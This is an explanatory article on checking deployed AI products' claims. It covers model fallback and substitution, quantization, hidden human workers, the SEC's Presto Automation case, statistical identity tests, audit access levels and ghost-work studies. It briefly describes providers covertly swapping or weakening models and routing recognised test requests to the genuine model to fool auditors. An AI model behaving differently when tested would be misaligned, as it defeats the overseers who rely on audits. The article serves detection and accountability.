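# Verifying what a deployed AI product actually does

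## What can be hidden behind an AI product's interface, and who needs to know

An AI product's interface is what the customer sees and uses, such as a chat window, a phone line or a form that returns a score. Its backend is everything that produces the result, which may include software, several AI models, other companies' services and people. Customers usually know only what the seller tells them about the backend. Verifying an AI product means gathering evidence about the backend that does not depend only on the seller's word.

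### One request and where it can go

Suppose a user types a question into a company's legal research assistant. The question goes first to application code, which is ordinary software the company wrote. This code might add standing instructions and passages from a database of court decisions, then send everything to a language model. It might instead match the question against a list of stock answers, in which case no AI model runs.

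If a model does run, the request normally travels through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests between programs. *Refusals and fallback*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, gives a sample exchange. The request names the model Claude Fable 5 and includes a short message and a limit of 1,024 tokens on the reply. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that models read and write, and providers bill by them. A second program, a safety classifier, screens the request. If the classifier flags it and the API customer has turned on fallback, Anthropic's servers run the same request on another model, Claude Opus 4.8. The reply then names Opus 4.8 and includes a log of both attempts: 535 input tokens and no output on Fable 5, then 412 input tokens and 264 output tokens on Opus 4.8. For about an hour, later messages in the same conversation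 can go straight to Opus 4.8.

The reply names the model that answered, so this exchange involves no deception, but the reply goes to the legal research company. The company's user sees only what the application code passes on, and a company that advertises "powered by Fable 5" may not pass on the model's name. In Anthropic's own apps, users see a notice of the switch and a label on the answer, according to its article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

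AI products also switch models for reasons other than safety. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described a router, a program that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each request. Smaller "mini" versions took over once a user reached a usage limit. A month later, OpenAI was also testing a router that moved sensitive conversations to other models message by message. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active when they asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). That is a weaker disclosure than a label, because users have to suspect a switch before they ask.

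A seller can also weaken a model without replacing or renaming it. Anthropic announced in its safety document for Fable 5 (excerpted in Willison, 2026) that it would limit some AI-development requests in ways users could not see. After the backlash reported by Fortune (2026), it promised more transparency, and it now lists such requests among those that fall back visibly.

The legal research company may not deal directly with the model's maker. It may rent from a host that runs copies of many models, or from a reseller, called a relay, that forwards requests to other providers. Each extra firm in the chain could save money by supplying a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls it model substitution when a provider covertly runs a different model from the one it advertises and bills for.

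There may also be a person behind the interface. AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* describes a service, closed to new customers since July 2026, that sends a model's low-confidence predictions, or a random sample of them, to human reviewers. If the business using the service sets the confidence threshold high enough, people handle most of the work, while the interface stays the same apart from some delay.

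### What a model is, and why its answers vary

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers fixed by training. Two copies with the same weights are the same model, whatever names their sellers give them. Given a piece of text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. After "My favourite colour is", it might give "blue" 50%, "green" 20% and thousands of other tokens the rest. The software draws one token at random in those proportions, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Because of this random drawing, called sampling, an honest provider can return two different answers to the same question, and one strange answer is poor evidence of anything.

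Some APIs return the logarithm of each token's probability along with the text. A token with a 50% chance has a log probability of about −0.69, and one with a 5% chance about −3.0. These values let a tester learn from one reply what would otherwise take hundreds of repeated questions to estimate.

Quantization means storing a model's weights less precisely. A model with 70 billion weights fills about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. At 4 bits it fills about 35 gigabytes, but each weight must be rounded to one of 16 levels. The smaller copy costs less to run and usually gives similar but not identical answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* treats undisclosed quantization as a form of substitution. A seller could reply that it is still the same model, and the advertised name alone does not settle the question.

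### Three kinds of claim

Sellers make claims about the backend that fall into three kinds, and each needs its own evidence.

An automation claim, such as "Our AI reads every contract," is a claim that software, rather than hidden people, does the work. The natural measure is the automation rate, the share of tasks completed without a human anywhere doing any part of them.

An autonomy claim is a claim about the role of people in normal operation, for example that the system runs without human help or that a person reviews what it does. "No lawyer needed" and "A qualified lawyer approves each memo" are both autonomy claims.

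A provenance claim says which model answers and where it came from: "runs on Fable 5", or "built in-house from scratch".

A company can describe its AI product accurately in one respect and falsely in another. For example, a transcription service might use no human typists, as promised, but run on a free model that the company has renamed and presents as its own invention.

Some companies present human work as AI, while others present software's decisions as human judgement. US prosecutors allege that the shopping app Nate did the former, and its founder has pleaded not guilty. GZERO Media's *What is "human-washing"?* describes a startup that advertised "We're not AIs" with a deepfake of its own chief executive. Companies can also misdescribe their use of AI without lying. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, found that many employers using automated recruitment tools were probably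 relying on them without meaningful human involvement, although most of these employers believed the tools only supported their decisions, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The facts can also be disputed. According to a report carried by Euronext, the Dutch regulator said that a computer had permanently deactivated some Uber drivers, while Uber denied ever automating such decisions.

Whether a company hides human work or software tends to depend on which it gains from hiding. Investors pay more for automation, which gives companies a reason to hide human workers. Companies also have reasons to hide software, because data protection law puts extra conditions on significant decisions that software makes alone, and job applicants may prefer a human reader. Checking only for hidden workers would miss these cases.

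### The term "AI washing"

AI washing is making false or exaggerated claims about the use or abilities of AI. The term is modeled on greenwashing, a word from the 1980s for companies overstating how kind their products are to the environment. Some accounts credit the AI Now Institute with first defining AI washing in 2019, but the market research firm Gartner (2017) was already using the term two years earlier, and BigDATAwire's *Now Trending* (2017) used it eight days after Gartner. "Artificial intelligence" had risen from outside the top 100 search terms on Gartner's website in January 2016 to seventh place in May 2017. By then, more than 1,000 vendors described themselves as AI vendors or said they used AI, many of them, in Gartner's view, "a little too indiscriminately".

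The term reached US securities enforcement in March 2024, when Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, used it in announcing settlements with two investment advisers, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026). Its meaning has since loosened, and a scholar writing in Fortune (2026) applies it to companies that oversell AI's benefits and gloss over its risks. A company can do that without saying anything false about its backend, so the older, narrower sense is the useful one for verification.

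### Who checks

Buyers want to know whether they are getting what they pay for, and often who reads the documents they upload. Investors care about the automation rate because a service delivered by software can grow without a matching increase in payroll. Insurers need to know whether promised safeguards exist before they price the risk. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* points out that researchers who run a benchmark through a third party's API get invalid results if the API served a different model from the one they meant to test. Regulators need to establish whether a claim was unlawful, or whether rules on automated decisions apply to a product whose seller says they do not.

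Most of these people end up relying on an auditor. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) distinguishes three types: internal auditors, who belong to the organisation; external auditors, whom it hires; and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, who work independently of it. Third-party auditors have no obligations to the seller, but they tend to get the least access.

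### Four levels of access

The lowest level is black-box access, which means testing from outside, through the interface or the API. Cen and Alur compare it to crash-testing a car without inspecting the parts, and argue that every auditor should have at least this much because the results concern the actual product and not a description of it. Outside testing can show that an endpoint (the network address where a provider answers requests) behaves unlike the model the provider claims to serve, or that answers arrive at human typing speed. It is much worse at showing what the backend contains. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that black-box access conceals which subsystems make up a product.

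Cen and Alur also make a stronger argument for black-box testing: a test of an AI system is bound to reflect how the system behaves in practice, whereas people who take part in an audit of, say, hiring decisions can misreport how they would decide. This holds for a bias audit of a system that everyone agrees is software, but not when the question is whether the system is software, since a hidden worker can take extra care over a test, and a provider that recognises the tester can send those requests to the genuine model. Cen and Alur list manipulation as an open problem.

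The next level is reading request logs, cloud bills, staffing contracts and records of computing use. These cover ordinary customers' requests as well as test ones, and an invoice from a call centre can settle an automation claim faster than weeks of probing. But the seller keeps these records and chooses which to hand over.

An inspector inside the company can check more by interviewing staff, watching live requests being handled, examining the weights and comparing the model under audit with the one customers reach. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits of leading AI developers into four assurance levels, which differ mostly in how well they can detect deception by the company. An audit of a few weeks with limited access finds honest mistakes and glaring contradictions, but relies largely on the company's own statements. One lasting months, with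 documents and interviews, finds sloppiness and gaps between policy and practice, but can still miss a "shadow" system that nobody mentions. The paper very loosely estimates the cost at $300,000–600,000 for the shorter kind and $1 million or more for the longer. Those figures are for whole safety audits of the largest developers, so checking a single claim about a small product should cost far less. The findings of either kind can quickly become outdated, since a provider can change models the day after the inspector leaves.

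The last level is signed technical proof, which relies on a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the file gives an unrelated string. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a string beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Finding a second file with the same hash is infeasible, so a hash can identify a set of weights without revealing them. In attestation, a processor hashes the software loaded on a machine and signs the result with a key built into the chip. The checker then compares the hash with the expected value.

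Attestation can therefore establish what one machine loaded, which an interview cannot. It does not show whether the customer's request went to that machine, or whether someone edited the answer afterwards. Brundage and colleagues reserve hardware attestation across a whole company for their highest level, which they judged infeasible in January 2026. The four levels are not a simple ranking, because the best evidence depends on the claim. A signed hash may be better evidence of provenance than a site visit, but payroll records are better evidence of hidden staff than hardware attestation.

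### How a statistical test can go wrong

Outside tests of a model's identity usually yield a probability, because models sample their outputs. Suppose the claimed model completes "My favourite colour is" with "blue" 50% of the time, and a cheaper substitute does so 70% of the time. The tester knows the first figure from a reference model (a trusted copy or official endpoint). Before sending the prompt 100 times, the tester decides to accuse the provider if "blue" comes back 60 times or more.

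An honest provider will reach 60 by chance in about 3 tests out of 100, which is the false alarm rate. A provider that always uses the substitute will reach it in about 99 out of 100, which is the test's power. With only 20 prompts and a threshold of 15, which keeps false alarms near 2%, the power falls to about 42%. A provider that substitutes only some requests is even harder to catch. If one request in five goes to the substitute, "blue" appears 54% of the time, and the 100-prompt test catches the provider only about 13% of the time. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) therefore treats the two cases separately. It measures detection on endpoints that substitute every request, and for mixed traffic it estimates the share of requests diverted.

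A tester who repeats a test with a 5% false alarm rate on twenty honest providers should expect to wrongly accuse one of them, on average.

A provider that stays under the test's threshold has not proved its honesty. Cen and Alur stress that such a test can reject its starting assumption but never confirm it, so the choice of assumption decides who has to produce the evidence. Their example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and asks for "statistically significant" results without naming the starting assumption. Under a presumption of compliance, an employer does best to hand over as little historical data as it can, whereas under the opposite presumption it has to supply enough data to overturn it.

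## Turning a sales claim into a statement that can be checked

Nobody can test the claim "95% automated" until the seller says what the 95% is a share of and whose work counts as human involvement. Without those definitions, a tester has to guess, and the seller can answer any bad result by saying it meant something else. Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, reported a rate above 95% for a drive-thru ordering product while people were typing in every order at the locations that used Presto's own technology.

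### The Presto Automation case

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, set out the facts in an order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (January 2025). Presto's main business had been tablets for paying at restaurant tables. In 2021, as it prepared to go public by merging with a listed shell company, it began promoting Presto Voice, which takes spoken orders at drive-thrus.

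Presto had no voice technology of its own ready for restaurants, so it licensed technology from another company, Hi Auto. From November 2021 to September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on Hi Auto's technology, and all of those units were at Presto's largest voice customer. In its filings, Presto called Hi Auto's technology "our technology" and "Presto's speech recognition technology". One press release mentioned Hi Auto once, as a partner in developing the product.

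In September 2022 Presto began installing a version built on its own technology for new customers. Software turned the driver's speech into text and displayed it to an agent, usually in the Philippines or India. The agent entered the order, and software read a confirmation back to the driver. This version could not complete an order without an agent. A later version, which Presto began piloting in June 2023, could complete some orders alone, but agents still entered about 70% of orders.

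Presto nevertheless told investors, in five registration statements filed between October 2022 and May 2023, that Presto Voice eliminated "human order taking". Its investor presentations also gave two rates, using the terms interchangeably: "automated order completion" of 95% to 99% at the largest customer, and "non-intervention" above 95%. For both rates, only help from the restaurant's own staff counted as an intervention, so an order typed in entirely by an agent abroad counted as a success. A stock analyst who followed the company had thought the terms covered intervention by any human, and learned in November 2023 that they did not. Presto had not verified the rates for the Hi Auto units, which came from Hi Auto.

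Presto's executives knew the wording was a problem. In January 2022 one wrote to another that with humans in the loop "accuracy is not a major concern". In October 2022 a senior executive warned colleagues against using "automation rate" with customers "because it infers no supervision which isn't true", and the group then discussed alternative terms. In January 2023 another executive objected that Presto was giving investors a figure above 95% "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work".

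Presto corrected the record only after it learned that the SEC was investigating. In October 2023 it disclosed its reliance on Hi Auto and its use of off-site agents. In November it said that over 70% of Presto Voice orders needed an agent, a figure repeated in press reports such as The Star's *AI-powered drive-thru is actually run almost entirely by humans*. In December, Presto explained in Presto Automation's *Form 8-K* (2023) that the November figure applied only to the few sites piloting the newer version, and that agents entered every order at the other sites using its technology. It also put its average non-intervention rate at 85%, with only certain restaurants reaching 95%. Because the November statement didn't specify the version or the sites, even this correction understated the human work at most restaurants.

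The SEC ordered Presto to cease and desist from further violations, and Presto consented without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2025) did not fine the company, citing its cooperation and remedial work, and also considered its financial condition. One of the provisions Presto violated requires only negligence, so the SEC did not need to show that anyone meant to deceive. The SEC also found that nobody at Presto was formally responsible for the accuracy of its filings. In *‘AI-Washing’*, the law firm Gunderson Dettmer describes the case as probably the SEC's first AI-washing action against a public company.

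Presto still sells Presto Voice and raised another $10 million in September 2026, according to QSR Web's *Presto raises $10M to expand drive-thru Voice AI technology* (2026).

### One log, several rates

Sellers quote several rates that sound like the automation rate but measure different things. The following example is invented, but it is modeled on Presto's later version.

Suppose a drive-thru system receives 1,000 orders. Restaurant staff take over for 50 of them, off-site agents enter 700, and software completes the remaining 250 alone. Agents watch 100 of those 250 live, ready to step in, but change nothing. Another 200 customers order from staff because the system is switched off.

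| Rate | Orders it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-intervention rate | No restaurant employee took over | 950 of 1,000 = 95% |
| Agent-free rate | No off-site agent entered the order | 300 of 1,000 = 30% |
| Automation rate | No person did any part of the order | 250 of 1,000 = 25% |
| Automation rate, all customers | As above, including customers who came while the system was off | 250 of 1,200 = 21% |
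| Unsupervised rate | No person took part or watched | 150 of 1,000 = 15% |

All five describe the same log correctly. The agent-free rate is higher than the automation rate because it includes the 50 orders that restaurant staff took over. Presto reported in a December 2023 filing that about 30% of orders at its pilot sites did not need an agent to enter them, and that people still supervised those orders. The automation rate at those sites was therefore at most about 30%, and the unsupervised rate could have been zero.

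The non-intervention rate is a reasonable measure. Suppose an employee working without the system needs 90 seconds per order, a takeover takes an employee two minutes, and agents spend one minute on each order they handle. Restaurant staff would then spend 100 minutes on the 1,000 orders instead of 1,500 minutes, a saving of 93%. A restaurant manager might not care who does the rest of the work, but an investor should, because the vendor is paying for another 700 minutes of human work. Presto's presentation to investors linked better margins to fewer agent hours and set rising targets for the share of orders without agent intervention, reaching 70% by the end of 2024.

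Some sellers may count automated steps instead of fully automated tasks. In the first version of Presto's own technology, software transcribed the order and spoke the confirmation, while a human agent entered it. Two of the three steps were automatic, but the automation rate was zero because every order needed a person.

### Rewriting an automation claim

The first step is to collect the seller's exact words wherever they appear, with dates, because descriptions of the same product can differ. Intel's *Lee’s Famous Recipe Chicken overcomes staffing shortage, improves order accuracy* (2024) says Hi Auto's system completed over 94% of orders "on its own" in a pilot. A one-page product summary by Hi Auto (2024), written a few weeks earlier, describes a blend of speech recognition, language understanding and "human oversight". The two descriptions can be consistent if "on its own" means without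 a restaurant employee, or if the oversight happens after the order, but a buyer would have to ask whether either is the case.

The next step is to get an answer to each of these questions:

1. What is the task, and when does it start and end?
2. Which tasks are in the denominator?
3. Whose interventions count?
4. Which version of the product produced the figure?
5. At which sites?
6. Over what period, and compared with what?
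7. Who measured it, and from which records?
8. Whose technology did the work?

The task needs a clear end, because work that people do just after that point isn't counted. If an order counts as finished when the software sends it to the kitchen, the count will leave out a correction that a human agent makes ten seconds later.

An AI ordering system's completion rate can depend as much on which visits are counted as on the technology. In June and July 2026 the market research company Intouch Insight sent mystery shoppers, who pose as ordinary customers, on 120 visits to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's restaurants that reportedly used voice AI. According to its *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026), the AI took some or all of the order on 92 visits and completed 77 orders. In the company's *Drive-Thru Study* (2025), the AI had taken the whole order in 72% of cases, handed over to an employee in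 21% and only greeted the customer in 7%. From 2025 to 2026, the completion rate therefore rose from 77% to 84% of the orders the AI started, but fell from 72% to 64% of all visits. Some of the 28 visits without AI ordering in 2026 may have been to restaurants where the system was off that day. Those visits matter to a manager deciding how many staff to schedule, but not to someone judging the software.

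PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) gives another figure for those three chains. Citing a QSR Magazine report, it says AI completed 40% of orders "without employee intervention". Neither of Intouch's denominators produces that figure.

Presto's figures depended on whose interventions counted, and outside observers cannot always tell who intervened. A shopper can hear an employee take over at the speaker. At a Presto restaurant in early 2023, however, the same shopper would have heard an automated voice confirm the order and could not have noticed the agent who entered it. Intouch's figures therefore measure only interventions that a shopper can notice, and a vendor's claim needs to cover the rest.

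The version number matters because a vendor can quickly change how much of the work people do. After the SEC began investigating, Presto introduced Pure AI, a version that removed remote monitors and let the software continue with orders it was less sure of. Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes* reports that the chief executive at the time told restaurants to expect worse results at first and said efficiency had since become "significantly higher", but gave no exact numbers. Rates measured on the earlier version could not be used to judge Pure AI.

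Results can vary widely between sites. A different Intouch study in 2025 found that employees intervened in 22% of AI orders. The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion* gives the rates for the three chains in the study as 3% at Bojangles, which uses Hi Auto, 30% at Taco Bell and 33% at Wendy's. The article leans towards Hi Auto throughout, and the samples were small. If the study divided its 120 visits equally, 3% is one order in 40. A system with a true intervention rate of 10% would need one intervention or none in 40 orders about 8% of the time.

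A claim about change over a period should include the starting figure. PYMNTS reported in December 2026 that orders needing "crew intervention" at the burger chain Checkers & Rally's had fallen by half since January. That could describe a fall from 40% to 20% or from 4% to 2%, which would have very different effects on staffing. "Crew intervention" also may not include help from people outside the restaurant.

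The last two questions go together when a vendor resells another company's product. Presto passed on Hi Auto's rates without checking them, and the SEC concluded that Presto knew too little about Hi Auto's technology to say that the units eliminated human order taking. A vendor in that position can honestly report only that its supplier claims a certain rate.

### "Our model" and "powered by"

Claims about who built a product's AI are often only two or three words long. "Our" can mean that the company trained the model from scratch, adapted someone else's model, licensed one, or put its brand on a service that another firm runs. In August 2023, after reading a Presto filing that left this unclear, employees of an investment bank asked Presto whether the supplier was "providing the underlying AI technology", whether Presto could keep serving its largest voice customer if the supplier left,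 and whether Presto had any voice contracts in which it owned all the technology. These questions are better than "Is it proprietary?" because a false answer to any of them would conflict with a contract. According to Gunderson Dettmer, SEC staff ask companies for much the same information, including whether they developed their AI or bought it.

A "powered by" claim can be checked if it states what share of the answers the model writes. Suppose users of the legal research company that advertises "powered by Fable 5" ask 1,000 questions in a week. Stock answers handle 400 of them, a cheap small model answers 350, Fable 5 answers 220, and 30 go to Fable 5 but fall back to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 has written 22% of all the answers, or 37% of those written by any model. The slogan is not exactly false, but most buyers would feel misled.

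A tester could check this claim: "In October, Claude Fable 5, through Anthropic's own API, wrote every answer in the research tool except those labelled with another model's name." The exact model name rules out an older or smaller model from the same family. Naming the API rules out a relay or a copy on someone else's servers, which might have less precise weights. If the company runs the model itself, it should state the precision of the weights instead. "Wrote every answer" rules out a product in which Claude Fable 5 only sorts the questions.

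### Accuracy of what, and with whose help

Presto's November 2021 press release promised speech recognition with "over 94% accuracy even in noisy environments". That could mean 94% of words, of menu items or of whole orders. If it means words, and each order contains ten words that matter, a system whose errors are independent would get only 54% of orders entirely right (0.94¹⁰). Real errors tend to cluster, for example when a truck is idling nearby, so the true figure would be higher, but still well short of 94%.

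An accuracy figure also depends on where in the process it is measured. Intouch's shoppers check whether the main item, side, drink and special requests are right, so a kitchen error counts against the system that took the order. A vendor that compared the order on the screen with a recording of the customer would not count kitchen errors. Intel's page compares Hi Auto's 95% order accuracy with 84.4% for human cashiers, which is fair only if both figures include the same kinds of error.

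In Intouch's 2025 drive-thru study, accuracy was 81% when the AI took the entire order and 95% when an employee stepped in. The 2026 accuracy figure at AI locations, 90.8%, matches 109 correct orders out of 120. No whole number of orders out of 92 or 77 gives 90.8%, so the figure seems to include the 28 visits where the AI took no part of the order.

A product's accuracy and automation figures can each be true but mislead when presented together. Suppose that in the invented log, software completed 250 orders alone and got 200 right, agents handled 700 and got 679 right, and staff took over 50 and got 48 right. The vendor can advertise 93% accuracy and 95% non-intervention, even though software working alone got only 200 of the 1,000 orders right.

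### Wording to put to a vendor

A buyer can send a vendor the following statement to fill in and sign. The example is about drive-thru orders, but a buyer of another product can replace "orders" with "contracts" or "support tickets", and "the kitchen" with whoever receives the result.

> Between [date] and [date], customers started [number] orders at [every site using the product], all on version [number]. Software alone completed [number] of these. No one, whether from the restaurant, the vendor or another company, entered, corrected or approved any part of them before the kitchen received them. People watched [number] of them live. [Name] checked [number] orders, chosen at random from those that software completed alone, against recordings of the customers and found [number] correct in every item. [Company] built the speech recognition and [company] runs it. [Exact model name and version]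 interpreted [percentage] of all the orders. [Name] calculated these figures from [records], which the buyer may inspect.

"Customers started" prevents the vendor from leaving out orders that people abandoned or that staff took over. A buyer who is planning staff levels also needs a separate count of orders from customers who came while the system was off. "Every site" rules out a figure from only the best restaurant, and the version number rules out a figure from a version the buyer will not receive.

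The second paragraph closes the loophole that Presto used. "Any other company" covers a supplier's agents as well as the vendor's, and "approved" covers a worker who clicks "OK" on every order without typing anything. The vendor has to declare live supervision separately because it costs money even when nobody intervenes.

If the sample includes only orders the software completed alone, the vendor can't credit the software with people's accuracy. Checking those orders against recordings also prevents the vendor from using the software's own transcripts as the standard, which would hide every mishearing.

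In the fourth paragraph, "built" and "runs" are separate because the answers may be two different companies. The percentage keeps a vendor from naming a famous model that handles only a few requests. The last paragraph rules out figures that the vendor has merely passed on. Some vendors will be unable to complete it because their supplier does not share its records. A buyer can still sign the contract, but should treat the automation rate as the supplier's unverified claim. Presto should have presented Hi Auto's rate that way.

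## What studies of hidden workers have found

Researchers lack the SEC's power to obtain internal messages like Presto's, so those who study the people behind AI products have mostly looked for the workers and asked them what they do.

This work is usually called ghost work, after *Ghost Work*, a 2019 book by the anthropologist Mary L. Gray and the computational social scientist Siddharth Suri. They surveyed and interviewed workers in the United States and India on four platforms, including Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and UHRS, Microsoft's in-house equivalent. A program can send a request to such a platform through an API, as it would to a model, and a person answers it. Their Harvard Business Review article, *The Humans Working Behind the AI Curtain*, gives Facebook's trending topics and the instant replies of customer service bots as examples. Gray and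 Suri also argue that better AI does not end this work, because each advance creates new jobs for human fixers. They call this "the paradox of automation's last mile", according to the New Statesman. The book is about the workers, so a buyer cannot use it to find out how much of a particular product's work is done by people.

### Training, verifying and imitating

Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020), in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, divided the work into three kinds. In preparation, people record speech or label images to train a model. In verification, they check and correct what a trained model produces. In impersonation, they do the task in place of the model.

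Preparation has no effect on the automation rate, however many people it takes, because it is finished before the customer's task begins. Impersonation lowers the rate every time it happens. The effect of verification depends on when the check takes place. One worker, whom the researchers call J., spent six months comparing a voice assistant's transcripts with the recordings. The assistant had already responded to its users, so her corrections could only improve later versions. At Julie Desk, a French start-up whose email assistant scheduled meetings, the founders said that the machine got 80% of the work right and people corrected the other 20%. But an operator approved every reply before it was sent, so the automation rate was zero.

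The three researchers studied France in 2017 and 2018. They posted a 25-minute questionnaire as a paid task on Foule Factory, a French platform, and received 908 complete responses. They then interviewed 72 of the respondents, 14 French workers on international platforms, three African workers with French clients, and three French clients and platform owners.

The questionnaire asked people to describe their last task, and the answers were mostly about preparation. Workers often did not know what their task was for. One person who had to circle tomatoes in photographs of salads could not see why, while another guessed that it was for a nutrition app. The evidence of impersonation came from people in the industry instead. A student who had seen the work first-hand as an intern said that a start-up advertised automated luxury travel recommendations but sent all of the work to people in Madagascar.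 A Paris entrepreneur said that "Madagascar is the leader in French artificial intelligence", but this was a complaint about competitors, which gave the entrepreneur an obvious reason to exaggerate.

### The Madagascar fieldwork

Casilli then studied data work in Madagascar with Clément Le Ludec and Maxime Cornet. The team interviewed 30 founders and employees at 22 Paris firms and found that the firms outsourced most of their data work to Malagasy contractors. It then interviewed 147 workers, managers and directors at ten of these contractors and sent a questionnaire to 296 data workers. Most earned between 96 and 126 euros a month, according to The Conversation's *How low-paid workers in Madagascar power French tech's AI ambitions*.

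*The problem with annotation*, by Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli, closely examines two products, based on remote interviews with 26 data workers and eight start-up employees. All company names are pseudonyms. AIView sold shops an algorithm that was supposed to spot shoplifters on their existing cameras and alert staff by phone. Workers said they received six-to-eight-second clips from the shops' live video and had less than a minute to label any theft. Labelling a clip as a theft or as suspicious sent an alert to the shop. Shifts covered nights and weekends. One worker said that if a child broke a bottle, the worker would label the clip suspicious and supermarket employees would respond.

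The study documents people doing in real time what a company sold as AI. The authors call this impersonation and describe the workers as acting mainly as remote security guards. It is less clear what the software did. Based on the workers' descriptions, the authors suspect that it only detected human figures and could not tell theft from shopping. It probably did at least that much, because AIView advertised almost 5,000 cameras, and watching them all would take about 300 people on every shift if each person could watch 16 at a time. Either 21 or seven of the workers interviewed were on the shoplifting project. The number is unclear because the methods section attaches the firms' names to the wrong products.

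The other product was a canteen checkout that recognised the dishes on a tray. Malagasy workers labelled photographs to train it, but did not identify dishes during checkout. When the software was unsure, it offered the customer three dishes to choose from, and a canteen employee could help if that failed. In *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, Williams and Miceli (2023) also count unpaid help from users as hidden labour. A vendor's automation rate might leave this help out.

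Both start-ups used the same contractor. An inspector visiting its office would have seen people labelling images for both products, and would have needed to ask how old the images were and what happened after each click.

### Field studies from 2025 and 2026

Most of the newer fieldwork is about preparation, content moderation and working conditions. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025) worked with a union of content moderators to map 17 outsourcing firms across 43 African countries, mostly serving North American and European clients. Respondents to their 81 questionnaires described short contracts and psychological stress. For *Data Work in Egypt*, Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) surveyed several hundred platform workers, who earned an average of $1.22 an hour. Most had used Microsoft's UHRS platform, which they reached through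 other companies. One said they were paid through Clickworker, which held the money for 39 days before sending it to PayPal. An auditor who looked only for payments from an AI company to workers would miss such arrangements.

Some of these workers are in the United States. AWU-CWA, a union, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers there, interviewed 15, and found that similarly poor conditions were widespread.

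Recent studies repeatedly describe secrecy. For *Ghostcrafting AI*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) spent eight months among platform workers in Bangladesh, interviewing 34 people and observing about 60 hours of training classes. Clients made workers sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes threatened legal action if they claimed credit for their work. Some workers used VPNs and borrowed identity documents to pose as Americans, so a platform's records may list the wrong country for them.

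*The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy* (Asia, 2025) is the recent account closest to live impersonation. Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan who also interviewed seven colleagues, describes being paid $0.05 a message to hold romantic and sexual conversations under invented identities. He usually had three to five identities available at once, and several operators could share one across shifts. Users sometimes asked whether he was real. He came to suspect that some of them thought they had bought an AI companion, but the company never told him. Whether this was AI impersonation depends on what the site promised its users, and he did not know which sites they came from. If the site promised real people, it was deceiving users about who they were talking to, but not about AI.

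In the short comic *Behind the Face of AI*, Clara and B (2026) describe working in France as human chatbots for a large social media company through the outsourcing platform Outlier. They call themselves AI trainers, which suggests that they were helping to prepare a system rather than answering users of a live one.

### How the researchers got in

The route a researcher takes to the workers largely determines which kinds of work come to light.

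| Route | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paid questionnaire on a platform | Tubaro and colleagues | Employees of contractors, and the purpose of tasks that clients do not explain |
| Introduction by an AI firm | Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli | Firms with more to hide, which would not make the introduction |
| Union of current and former workers | Pidoux and colleagues | Workers with no contact with the union, who may have fewer complaints |
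| Training centres, charities and social media | Rahman and Sultana | Workers whom contractors hire directly |
| A worker's own account | Asia | The client's identity and what the customer was told |

Access through a firm can also make researchers dependent on the industry they are studying. Automatik, the start-up behind the canteen checkout, introduced the Madagascar researchers to its contractor, and an unnamed AI start-up gave money to pay interviewees. Access through Automatik also let the researchers see the chat channel in which the company answered annotators' questions, which workers alone could not have shown them.

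None of these studies took a random sample of AI products and traced each one back to its workers, so they cannot show what share of products depends on hidden workers. People often instead quote a figure from the investment firm MMC Ventures, which reviewed 2,830 supposed AI start-ups in Europe in 2019 and found no evidence of AI in about 40% of them. A company without AI may simply be running ordinary software, so this figure isn't good evidence of how often companies hide human labour behind AI, although Williams and Miceli treat it as a sign of that.

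### Why firms use people

One reason companies use people in place of AI is cost. Tubaro and colleagues reported that precisely outlining every object in one training image cost a few dollars, and a developer may need many images. In the Madagascar study, pay started at about $0.41 an hour. At that rate, staffing one position around the clock costs about $70 a week in wages, before the contractor's margin. A start-up with few customers can find this cheaper than building a model. Tubaro and colleagues concluded that impersonation would persist as long as people were cheaper than software. That comparison has changed since their fieldwork, and language models can now write the kind of scheduling emails that Julie Desk's operators had to approve. The French cases are therefore better evidence of how a company can hide workers than of which products use hidden workers today.

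Firms also use people to collect training data, handle rare cases and find out whether anyone wants a product before building it. Julie Desk's founders did the assistant's work by hand for eight months, then had data scientists code the patterns they had noticed. Doing the work by hand first can keep a start-up from automating the wrong thing. Google's Duplex, which phoned restaurants to make bookings, used people for up to a quarter of its calls in 2019, which Tubaro and colleagues describe as a way to train it gradually. Customers also benefit when a person makes a booking that would otherwise fail. Amazon was open about using people from the start, advertising Mechanical Turk as "artificial artificial intelligence".

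The strongest objection to using hidden workers is about privacy. People may tell a machine things they would not tell a stranger, and J. complained about what she overheard in users' recordings. Investors can also lose out if they think they are paying for software.

Disclosure could meet both objections, but users, buyers and investors need to know different things. Users need to be told, before they type or speak, that people may read and answer their messages and that the company may keep those messages for training. Buyers need to know the automation rate and which kinds of task go to people. Investors need to know that the software does not exist yet, what the human work costs, and when the trial will end, because a trial with no end date can become the company's normal way of operating without anyone announcing it.

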